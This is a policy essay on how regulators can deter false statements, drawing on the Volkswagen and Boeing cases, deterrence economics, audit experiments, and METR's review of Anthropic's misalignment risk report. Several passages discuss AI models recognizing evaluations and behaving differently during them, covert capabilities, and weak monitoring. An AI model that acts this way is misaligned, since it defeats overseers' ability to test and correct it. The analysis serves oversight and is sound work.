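A carmaker must obtain a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model. Manufacturers run most of the emissions tests themselves, and the EPA repeats some in its own laboratory, where the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Manufacturers must also disclose any software that weakens the emission controls. But the EPA took it on trust that a car would behave on the road as it had on the rollers.

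Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that monitored steering, speed, air pressure and engine running time. If these matched the pattern of a laboratory test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and the car released far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease.

The Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first notice to Volkswagen. The company must have known that the law was enforced. It had paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a complaint about devices that switched off emission controls, and in 1998 several makers of truck engines paid $83.4 million in penalties over software much like Volkswagen's.

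The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in real driving. It hoped to show European governments that the cars could meet strict American limits, and was not looking for cheating. The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They installed a portable analyzer in each car to sample the exhaust continuously while they drove five routes in California, including highways, city streets and hilly country roads. They also drove the Passat nearly 2,500 miles, mostly on highways between Los Angeles and Seattle.

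On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both passed when the team tested them on rollers at a California state laboratory. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except in the hills, so it was unlikely that the equipment was faulty or that the limit was unrealistic for a diesel. The project cost less than $100,000 and required nothing from Volkswagen except its cars.

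They published the results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of fraud, because a defect could have caused the same gap. Volkswagen encouraged that idea for over a year, blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and began a recall in December 2014. When it pleaded guilty, it admitted that a software update it had presented to owners as an improvement had helped the cars recognize the test more accurately.

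California's officials kept testing the recalled cars and found that they still polluted too much. The state and the EPA then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess pollution. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told California officials, against his supervisors' instructions, that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted this on 3 September.

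Volkswagen did not tell the truth for six years despite a possible fine of $18 billion, but the prospect of losing the next year's sales helped to bring it out within months. A regulator can refuse a certificate quickly and without proving fraud, because the company has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell anything. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 requires approval before a developer releases a model, so the European Commission would have to make the case for withdrawing one.

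In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. Courts sentenced one of its engineers to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. Volkswagen admitted that about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents as the investigation approached, so fear of punishment had also encouraged a cover-up.

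### Boeing told one part of the FAA and not another

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft in the United States, the FAA must decide whether it is airworthy and how much extra training its pilots need. Separate groups make the two decisions. For the 737 MAX, the training group relied on a small team of Boeing's technical pilots to report every relevant difference from the previous 737.

Boeing wanted the group to choose "Level B" training, which a pilot can finish on a tablet in a few hours. The main alternative required time in a full flight simulator. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in January 2021, Boeing accepted that it had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training.

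The important difference was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group, accurately at the time, that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passengers would never experience. Boeing then extended the software to almost the whole speed range, including speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but did not tell the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

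Boeing's chief technical pilot discovered the change in a simulator on 15 November 2016. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told either of them about the change.

At that point Boeing had an outdated statement on file, like a developer that leaves old test results on its website after training the model further. The deception began when the two pilots did not correct the statement. A week later the chief pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January 2017. The group agreed, and neither its final report of July 2017 nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS.

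On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after the crash. The colleague, who had become chief technical pilot, told the group that he hadn't known either. The 737 MAX kept flying while the FAA and Boeing worked on changes to the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the model three days later.

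Knowingly lying to the FAA was already a crime under section 1001, and Boeing had reason to know from its own record how enforcement worked. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the company's 1989 criminal conviction, a 2006 agreement over procurement fraud and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

The FAA as an organization did have the missing fact. A company that tells one office but not another can later argue, with some justification, that it told the regulator. California divides the work between the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General, so a company could make the same argument there. An official who asks a company for a full list can guard against this by asking it to include changes it has already reported to another office.

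### The criminal case against Boeing

The Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021 and on the same day agreed to put the case on hold for three years. News reports put the cost to Boeing at $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines (including what Boeing had already paid them) and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had saved on simulator training. A fine equal to the gain leaves a company no worse off than if it had told the truth, although the grounding cost Boeing many billions more.

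Prosecutors also decided against an independent monitor, partly because they blamed the deception on two employees and partly because Boeing had begun to improve its compliance program. They had Boeing report on its own progress instead, which was a remarkable choice because the case involved a regulator that had relied too much on what Boeing told it.

Two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Federal accident investigators later found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during assembly without recording it and had not replaced the four bolts that held it.

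In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice declared that Boeing had broken their earlier agreement. The department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. When Boeing certifies to the FAA that an aircraft is airworthy, it relies on "stamps", the marks workers make to confirm that they have finished a task properly. The company had received hundreds of reports of improper stamping. In April 2024 it disclosed that employees at its factory in Charleston, South Carolina, had stamped work on the 787 that nobody had done.

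The department found that these employees did not understand the stamping policy and had not received effective training on it. A larger fine on Boeing would have done little to deter them, because they didn't realize that a federal certification depended on their stamp. An AI company could have the same problem if an engineer ticks "evaluation complete" in an internal tool without knowing that the company's lawyers will copy the entry into a statement to a regulator.

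Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December, according to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department offered to drop the charge in return for another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the crash victims' families and at least $455 million of spending on compliance, quality and safety. The new fine brought the total to $487.2 million, the legal maximum of twice Boeing's gain. The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) describes the deal as "$1.1 billion in fines", but only about a fifth of that was a fine.

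Boeing had signed a detailed admission of the facts. Prosecutors still argued that a jury might acquit the company entirely, the radio station 860 AM The Answer reported. A jury had already acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in March 2022, a verdict that One Mile at Time's *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & “Felon” Label* also mentions. If prosecutors doubted they could convict Boeing with the pilots' own messages as evidence, they would probably have more doubts about convicting an AI company whose staff honestly disagreed about what a test had shown.

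O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. According to the families' lawyer, he agreed with many of their objections and found that the deal did not serve the public interest, but that he had no legal power to block it. The Fifth Circuit denied the families' petitions on 31 March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). More than seven years after the crashes, no court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over the deception. The department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new two-year agreement.

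### Who found out, and how long it took

| | Facebook | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator trusted | Facebook's description of its own systems | That cars behaved on the road as in the laboratory | Technical pilots to report changes to the aircraft |
| Maximum penalty at the time | 1% of turnover | $37,500 per car, plus criminal penalties | A criminal fine of twice the gain; prison for individuals |
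| What exposed the problem | Facebook's plans for a new product | Road tests by university researchers | A fatal crash |
| How long the regulator was misled before that | 21 months after the formal reply | More than five years | Nearly two years after the pilots learned of the change |
| Time from exposure to the first fine | 11 months | 32 months | 26 months |
| Fines and civil penalties | €110 million | $4.3 billion | $487.2 million |

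Formal powers to demand documents were useful in these cases once someone had reason to be suspicious. Facebook's internal documents helped the Commission show what the company's staff had known in 2014, and the Boeing pilots' chat messages became central to the criminal case. A company could still slow an investigation, and prosecutors complained that Boeing's conduct had "frustrated" theirs for its first six months.

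The Volkswagen case is the most encouraging one for an understaffed AI regulator, because outsiders tested the cars at low cost and without needing permission. Researchers can buy access to a released AI model as easily as the West Virginia team could get a Jetta. But outsiders cannot reach internal models or the monitoring of agents, so a regulator without inspectors or embedded evaluators would have to wait for an event like Facebook's product announcement or Boeing's crash to reveal false information about them.

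The Volkswagen case also shows that a regulator's own test can mislead it. The EPA's procedure was public and never changed, so software could recognize it. An AI model can also recognize a test and behave differently during it, even if no engineer planned this. In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict. The AI Office could similarly vary its tasks and compare a model's behavior in evaluations with its behavior in ordinary use.

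### What the penalties changed

The penalties repaired some of the damage. Volkswagen had to buy back or fix at least 85% of the affected cars and accept an independent monitor for three years. Boeing appointed its first chief compliance officer in 2020, while under investigation, and then wrote new rules on how staff communicate with regulators.

It is harder to find evidence that these penalties made other companies honest. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion civil penalty over claims that it had put illegal software in pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2019 model years. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing, but if the government was right, some of those trucks were built after Volkswagen had pleaded guilty. Since fining Facebook in May 2017, the European Commission has fined two more companies for misleading it about mergers, General Electric in 2019 and Sigma-Aldrich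 in 2021. Both had given their false answers before the Facebook fine, so these cases don't show whether it deterred anyone.

### Why famous scandals are a poor guide

These three cases are famous because the threat of a penalty failed and the failure became public, so they don't show how often such threats work. Suppose 100 companies are tempted to mislead a regulator, the threat stops 90 of them, and two of the other ten are caught. News readers see two scandals and may conclude that penalties don't work, even though the threat stopped 90 of the 100. They would also see two scandals if the threat had stopped only ten companies and two of the other 90 had been caught.

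The delays in the table, which range from 21 months to more than five years, distort the picture in the other direction because they leave out false statements that are never discovered. The real average delay is therefore longer than these cases suggest. If Facebook had never wanted to match accounts, for example, regulators might still believe its 2014 answer.

These cases can show only that a very large possible penalty does not guarantee honesty, even from a company with plenty of lawyers and a history of enforcement against it. To estimate how often the threat of a penalty works, researchers have to compare people or companies that face it with similar ones that do not.

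AI safety claims are also harder to check than the claims these three companies made. The West Virginia team could express the Jetta's emissions as a multiple of a legal limit, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. The EU and California set no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a developer accused of a false statement could cite any disagreement between evaluators in its defense. Volkswagen had much less room to dispute the findings, yet it kept offering explanations for 15 months.

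## How large a fine must be and how likely detection: a calculation and two field experiments

A company tempted to mislead a regulator can compare what the lie would earn with the fine it would face if caught. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker built a model of crime on that comparison, which can be used to estimate roughly how large a fine must be for a given chance of detection. By this estimate, the EU's maximum fine could deter a very large developer from a lie that would earn it $100 million if the Commission punished one such lie in twelve, but a single $1 million penalty in California could not deter it even if the state punished every one. Experiments with Danish taxpayers and Indian pollution auditors show how well the idea applies in practice.

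### When a lie pays

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 article) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

Suppose a company is risk neutral, so it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million like a sure loss of $1 million. It gains G from a lie, and a regulator or court fines it F with probability p. Lying is profitable on average when G is larger than the expected penalty, p × F. To deter the lie, p must be at least G divided by F.

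The table applies the maximum penalties in the laws already described to a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion. A biology test has gone badly, and an honest report would delay the launch of the developer's new model. Launching on time is worth an extra $100 million.

| Penalty | Maximum for this developer | Chance of punishment needed to deter the $100 million lie | Largest gain that a 10% chance would deter |
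|---|---|---|---|
| EU, misleading answer about a model (3% of turnover) | $1.2 billion | 8.3% | $120 million |
| EU, misleading answer about an AI system (1% of turnover) | $400 million | 25% | $40 million |
| California, New York and Illinois together, later violation | $7 million | Even certainty is not enough | $700,000 |
| California alone, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough | $100,000 |
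| Federal false-statement law, basic fine on a company | $500,000 | Even certainty is not enough | $50,000 |

The EU figure assumes that the lie gains this developer $100 million, which is less than it takes in on an average day. If the delay would cost it more than $1.2 billion in profit, the EU's fine could not deter the lie either, even if the Commission caught every liar. A month's lead over competitors might well be worth that much. The gain is the least certain number in the calculation, and the company knows it far better than the regulator does.

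Becker concluded that a government can save money by convicting fewer offenders and fining them more, which should appeal to a short-staffed regulator. Catching offenders takes police, judges and investigators, while collecting a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about p × F, the government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter just as many people. Taken to its limit, the argument favors an enormous fine that the government almost never imposes. Becker thought this reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but severely punished those they convicted.

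The argument cannot reach that limit because the law caps the fine. The Commission can fine the invented developer at most $1.2 billion, so the chance of punishment must be at least 8.3% to deter the lie.

### What the formula leaves out

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The Commission fined Facebook about half the maximum for its misleading answers about WhatsApp. At half the maximum, the hypothetical developer would pay $600 million, and the chance of punishment would have to rise to 17%.

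Fines also arrive late. If the developer expects to pay five years after the lie and values money at 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine is worth $745 million to it today, which raises the chance of detection needed to deter the lie from 8.3% to 13%. If the fine is also only half the cap, the chance needed is 27%.

Counting several violations helps most where the penalty for each one is small. California would need to be certain of proving at least 100 violations for its penalties to match the developer's $100 million gain. A court might reach that number by counting every web page that carries the false claim as a separate violation, but a developer could reasonably doubt that any judge would do so.

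A court order to hand over the profits is more useful. The developer then loses the $100 million and also pays the fine, so the chance of punishment needed to deter the lie becomes G divided by the sum of G and F. The EU figure falls only slightly, to 7.7%. In California, deterrence goes from impossible to very hard, since the state would have to punish 99% of such lies.

Reputation can matter far more than a small fine. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review of research, notes that the risk of reputational damage can be a powerful deterrent for public companies. If exposure would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers, a 20% chance of exposure would be enough to deter a lie even with a $1 million penalty. But customers may also leave a company that honestly reports a dangerous test result. Only the extra loss from having lied gives the company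 a reason to tell the truth, and that loss could be small if customers leave because of the danger.

The person who writes a false statement may also stand to gain and lose different amounts from the company. Suppose a product manager will receive a $3 million bonus for launching on time. Shareholders would pay any fine, perhaps years after she has left, so her own expected penalty may be close to zero unless the law can punish her personally. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding up lost earnings and the value of lost freedom. If she would give up $20 million to avoid prison, a chance of prison above 15% would outweigh the bonus. The federal false-statement law, which looks ineffective in the table, could therefore deter her.

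The calculation fails for a catastrophe because a court can't collect more than a company has, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company could pay at most $200 billion, and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $2 billion. It would save money by not spending $3 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger. A fine for a false safety statement partly avoids this problem, because the regulator can impose it before anyone is hurt and while the company can still pay.

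### How a few checks can discipline many reports

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a simpler problem. An investor puts money into a firm, and only the firm's owner can see how much the project earns. The investor can pay for an audit to find out. If the owner's payments depended only on the earnings he reported, he would always report low ones.

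One solution is for the owner to promise a fixed payment and be audited only when he says he cannot make it. This resembles ordinary debt, where outsiders inspect a firm's books only after a bankruptcy. Townsend then showed that the two sides can do better by agreeing in advance to audit reports of low earnings at random, with a known probability below 100%. An owner who hides high earnings risks losing everything he kept, so the chance of an audit is enough to keep him honest, and the two sides save the cost of the other audits.

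The more an owner could lose, the rarer audits can be. In some versions of the model, the probability of an audit can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it can never be zero, because then "there are no disincentives to cheating".

Suppose five AI developers each file 12 factual claims a year with a regulator, such as "we ran this test on this version and got this score". The regulator can check one claim in twelve by investigating only five of the 60. If it picks the five at random after the companies have filed, every claim is equally likely to be checked, so a company can't limit its care to the claims it expects officials to examine.

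The regulator can further narrow the lottery that decides which reports to check. Townsend's owner lies by reporting low earnings, which excuse him from paying, whereas an AI developer gains by reporting that it found no danger. Officials can therefore direct most of their checks at reports that found no danger and largely trust those that admit it.

However, Townsend assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error. An AI regulator cannot assume that, so p is the product of three chances: that the regulator checks the claim, that the check exposes the falsehood, and that the authority then proves its case and imposes the fine. If the second and third are each 50%, the regulator must check a third of the claims to reach 8.3%, which means 20 investigations instead of five. If a check exposes only one falsehood in five and 40% of those cases end in a fine, p is 8%, still below 8.3%, even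 when the regulator checks every claim. More inspectors would not help in that case, and the regulator would need better tests or a higher cap on fines.

The regulator must also keep up the random checks after they succeed. When they work, companies tell the truth and nearly every check finds nothing, so a budget committee will ask why the regulator keeps spending money on them. Townsend's two parties settle the odds beforehand with a device both can see, such as an urn, so neither can quietly drop the audits later. A regulator could approximate this by publishing the share of claims it will check and the number it has checked so far.

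### Why it may pay not to test

All of this concerns a company that knows the truth and is thinking of hiding it. A penalty that applies only when a company knows its statement is false can make the company prefer not to find out the truth.

Suppose the invented developer has not yet run its biology test. The test would cost $5 million, and the company thinks it has a 20% chance of finding a serious danger. Reporting the danger honestly would again cost $100 million in delay. The table shows the company's average cost for each choice under weak enforcement (an expected penalty of $10 million for lying) and strong enforcement ($120 million).

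| Choice | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and report honestly | $25 million | $25 million |
| Test, and lie if the result is bad | $7 million | $29 million |
| Do not test, and write "we know of no serious danger" | $0 | $0 |

Strong enforcement makes honesty cheaper than lying for a company that has run the test. But it also raises the lowest possible cost of testing from $7 million to $25 million, while not testing still costs nothing. A legislature that only increased the fine for lying could therefore reduce testing as well as lying.

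Real developers have other reasons to test. Their engineers want to know what they have built, customers ask questions, and a dangerous model could ruin the company. Still, the table shows that the penalty discourages testing. To counter that, the law has to either require the test or punish a company that should have known. The EU Act does both. SB 53 is weaker because it requires reasonable care in what a developer says but sets no minimum test.

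A fine for knowing lies does even less to prevent honest errors, because a company that believes its statement is true sees no risk in making it. A negligence rule would give the company a reason to check. If there is a 2% chance that faulty grading software has hidden a danger, a 10% chance that the regulator would discover this and impose a fine, and the fine is $1.2 billion, leaving the software unchecked costs the company $2.4 million on average. It should be willing to spend up to that much on a review that would reliably catch the fault.

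Punishing every error, however careful the company was, would encourage developers to write less. If a safety report contains 50 specific claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong by accident, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong. Cutting the report to five claims would reduce that chance to 5%. The company could also replace "the model failed 94 of 100 tasks" with "the model showed limited ability", which no one could disprove. Laws that punish false statements therefore need to specify what a report must contain, including which numbers.

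### Threat letters and employers' records in Denmark

The model predicts that people will report more honestly if they think an audit is more likely. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested this with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, 2011).

In the first year, the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The following year, before people finalized their returns, it randomly divided the employees in both halves into thirds. One third got a letter saying that the authority would certainly audit them, another third got a letter saying that it would audit half of the people in their group, and the rest got no letter. Because the audits and letters were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups must have come from them, apart from sampling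 error.

People who had been through an audit reported more income the next year than people who had not, which suggests that the experience raised their estimate of the risk. The letters also raised reported income, and in an earlier version of the paper Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that the effect grew with the audit probability stated in the letter. This is good evidence for the deterrence model, because the letters changed only people's beliefs about their chance of being checked and left the penalties the same.

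In the first-year audits, evasion was close to zero on income that Danish employers, banks and pension funds report directly to the tax authority. Taxpayers evaded tax on roughly 40% of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Since most Danish income is of the first kind, overall evasion was only about 2%.

Economists had long puzzled over why so many people pay their taxes when audits are rare and fines are moderate. The Danish results suggest that most of them had little opportunity to cheat, whereas one popular explanation had been that they were simply honest. If an employee leaves out half her salary, her return won't match her employer's report, and a computer can detect the mismatch without an audit. Her chance of being caught is therefore close to 100%, whatever the audit rate. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits affected the reporting of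 this kind of income, because there was almost no evasion to remove.

A regulator of AI developers could learn more from the evidence on employers' reports than from the evidence on letters. Other organizations hold records that can be used to check some of a developer's claims. A cloud provider knows how much computing power it sold, an outside laboratory has its own copy of the test it ran, and a company that an escaped agent attacked has its own logs. An official who collects these records can catch a false statement by comparing them with what the developer said. But nobody else has a record of what a developer's unreleased model can do, just as nobody else has a record of a self-employed plumber's cash jobs.

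An outside laboratory that hopes for more work from the developer may be less reliable than an employer reporting wages. The employer has its own tax reasons to record the wages it pays and little reason to help a worker hide them.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The industrial Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested whether a different arrangement would make the auditors more truthful.

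The old system already had penalties and safeguards. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and it could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. It disconnected about a tenth of the plants in the study at least once in the year before the experiment. Auditors had to meet technical standards, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator did not trust the audit reports, so it hardly used them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

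The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose lenient ones. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 per plant, which covered the cost of real measurements. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

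Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking too good. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

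The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though suspiciously many dust readings still fell just below the limit. Several audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another.) The drop was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest punishments. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The penalties for polluting had not increased, so the plants presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports and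 act on them.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether heavy penalties can make up for weak checking, and in Gujarat they did not. The state had been able to impose ruinous penalties on dishonest auditors and polluting plants for more than a decade, yet the reports were still largely fabricated.

The experiment also offers some evidence on the incentive not to test. Plants under the old system paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800. Some auditors would sell a report for as little as $200. At those prices, auditors must often have filled in the form without taking all the measurements. The parallel with a developer that avoids a biology test is imperfect, because these auditors invented numbers instead of saying they didn't know. Still, someone who competes on price and faces no check will tend to skip the expensive part of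 the job, which here was taking the measurements.

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. Some would probably fail alone. A flat fee, for example, does little if the plant can still pick its auditor. Two findings hint at the separate effects. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when their pay began to depend on accuracy. And auditors who had recently had a surprise visit at a plant under the old system became more accurate at such plants, apparently because they realized that someone might check there too.

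### Does certainty deter more than severity?

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect on p × F as doubling the chance of punishment. Criminologists mostly think the chance of punishment matters more for deterrence. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment.

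The summary draws on the work of the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose own review, *Deterrence*, is more careful. He picks out five studies of prison that he finds convincing. In one, many more people paid their court fines when they faced a real and immediate threat of a short time in jail. In another, Californians with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people with one. But much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no visible effect on homicide. The other two studies found no clear drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts take over, although the punishments became much harsher.

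He concludes from this that making an already long sentence longer deters very few people. The jail threat worked because it was almost certain to be carried out and because jail is unpleasant, so being caught has to lead to something the offender wants to avoid.

That qualification is important for AI laws. Research on prison sentences compares severe punishments with more severe ones, but a $1 million penalty is tiny for a company with $40 billion in turnover, comparable to a $1.25 fine for someone who earns $50,000 a year. Even if California made that penalty certain, the developer's calculation would not change much. On these numbers, California first needs a larger penalty, while the EU already has a large one and needs to show that it can catch violators.

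There is another reason the criminologists' ranking may not apply to companies. Becker pointed out that offenders who respond more to a rise in the chance of detection than to an equal percentage rise in the fine must enjoy risk, at least within the range of punishments they face. This may be true of some burglars, but it seems less true of a company with a board and a legal department. If such a company dislikes risk, raising the fine should deter it slightly more than raising the chance of detection by the same percentage.

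Research on companies themselves is thinner. Simpson and colleagues found 265 eligible studies of laws, inspections and punishments. The estimated effects of punitive sanctions leaned toward deterrence, but few were statistically significant. Weaker study designs tended to show stronger results, which suggests that some of the apparent deterrence came from poor methods. Researchers also have no reliable count of undetected corporate offenses.

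A later meta-analysis, *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), pooled results from 58 studies. Among strategies used alone, only "regulatory policy", a category that includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Combinations of measures did better. Schell-Busey and colleagues compare these combinations to "responsive regulation", in which officials start with persuasion and turn to heavier measures if a company won't cooperate. The AI Office's preference for informal dialogue before formal demands fits that approach, provided the Office eventually uses heavier measures when companies don't cooperate.

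### From thousands of taxpayers to a handful of developers

The Danish authority could audit about 20,000 people and learn from the average. A regulator of frontier AI deals with perhaps ten companies, so it could examine each one every year instead of choosing among them by lottery. A lottery makes more sense for choosing which of a company's claims to check. The Danish letters would also be easy to copy. The AI Office could tell each provider that it will ask for the raw records behind, say, a quarter of the test results in its next safety report. Providers would have to believe the threat, though, and the AI Office has never announced a model evaluation, so it has given them no reason to raise their estimate of the risk of being checked.

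Gujarat's repeat visits would also work quite well for checking claims about test scores. An official with access to the same version of a model could rerun a random fifth of the developer's tests with the same questions and grading rules. The scores would differ slightly, because models do not always give the same answer twice, but a drop from 98% of dangerous requests refused in the report to 60% in the rerun would need an explanation. Reruns would catch invented numbers and probably some faulty grading software.

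Repeating a test would not reveal that it is weak, because an official who repeats a poor biology quiz will get the same reassuring score. Gujarat's engineers could safely repeat the auditors' methods because the law specified what to measure and set the limits.

Random assignment would also be somewhat less effective for AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and plants could not reject the auditor they were assigned. Evaluators of frontier models are much scarcer, and even one whom the state assigned and paid, as California's AB 1 might allow, would know which companies could hire her next year. The accuracy bonus would be difficult to copy because it depends on a second measurement that everyone accepts as correct.

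The chance that a check exposes a falsehood therefore varies widely from claim to claim. It may be 90% for "we ran this test on 3 March and the model scored 12%", because the Commission can compare the claim with the logs. It could easily be below 10% for "our model would not help a novice make a pathogen", because experts may disagree about the answer even with full access. If the chance is 10% and half of the exposed cases end in a fine, the Commission would punish only 5% of these lies even if it checked every such claim. The invented developer would then need to face a fine of at least $2 billion, or 5% of its turnover, to make the lie unprofitable.

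## Outside reviewers and whistleblowers: what METR's review of Anthropic found

A short-staffed regulator can get help from people who have already seen the evidence, such as a developer's own employees and outside experts the developer invites in. In October 2026 METR, the nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o3, published a review of how Anthropic had assessed the danger from its own models. METR agreed that the risk was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That criticism is about weak evidence, which laws against false statements mostly do not punish.

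### What Anthropic argued

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues over nearly 60 pages that misalignment in the models the company had in July was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic thought its models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It expected little harm from known kinds of misbehavior. It thought a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned in everything it did without the company realizing. If such a model did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, a weaker claim than the "likely" it used for known problems.

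Anthropic listed several ways it could be mistaken. Its models might be better at acting covertly or recognize tests more often than it believed, and their abilities or behavior might change suddenly as they grew. It also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and included that review.

### What METR saw and why it was not convinced

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Because Anthropic controlled all the evidence, the review was an expert reading of the company's own account and did not verify it.

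METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This matters because the company can no longer rely on limited ability once it builds a more capable model, while good safeguards might still work on that model.

METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism because readers learn almost nothing from a reassuring report, even an honest one, if the company would probably have published it even when the risk was high. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk is high, and that a company with low-risk models would publish a reassuring report 95% of the time. If a company with high-risk models would publish one only 10% of the time, a reassuring report cuts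 the reader's estimate to 0.6%. If its methods are so insensitive that it would publish one 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 4.2%.

After seeing examples that were left out of the public version of the report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn the public about this, but ordinary readers could not check its judgment without seeing the examples.

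Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. It gave feedback on a draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes without altering their conclusions.

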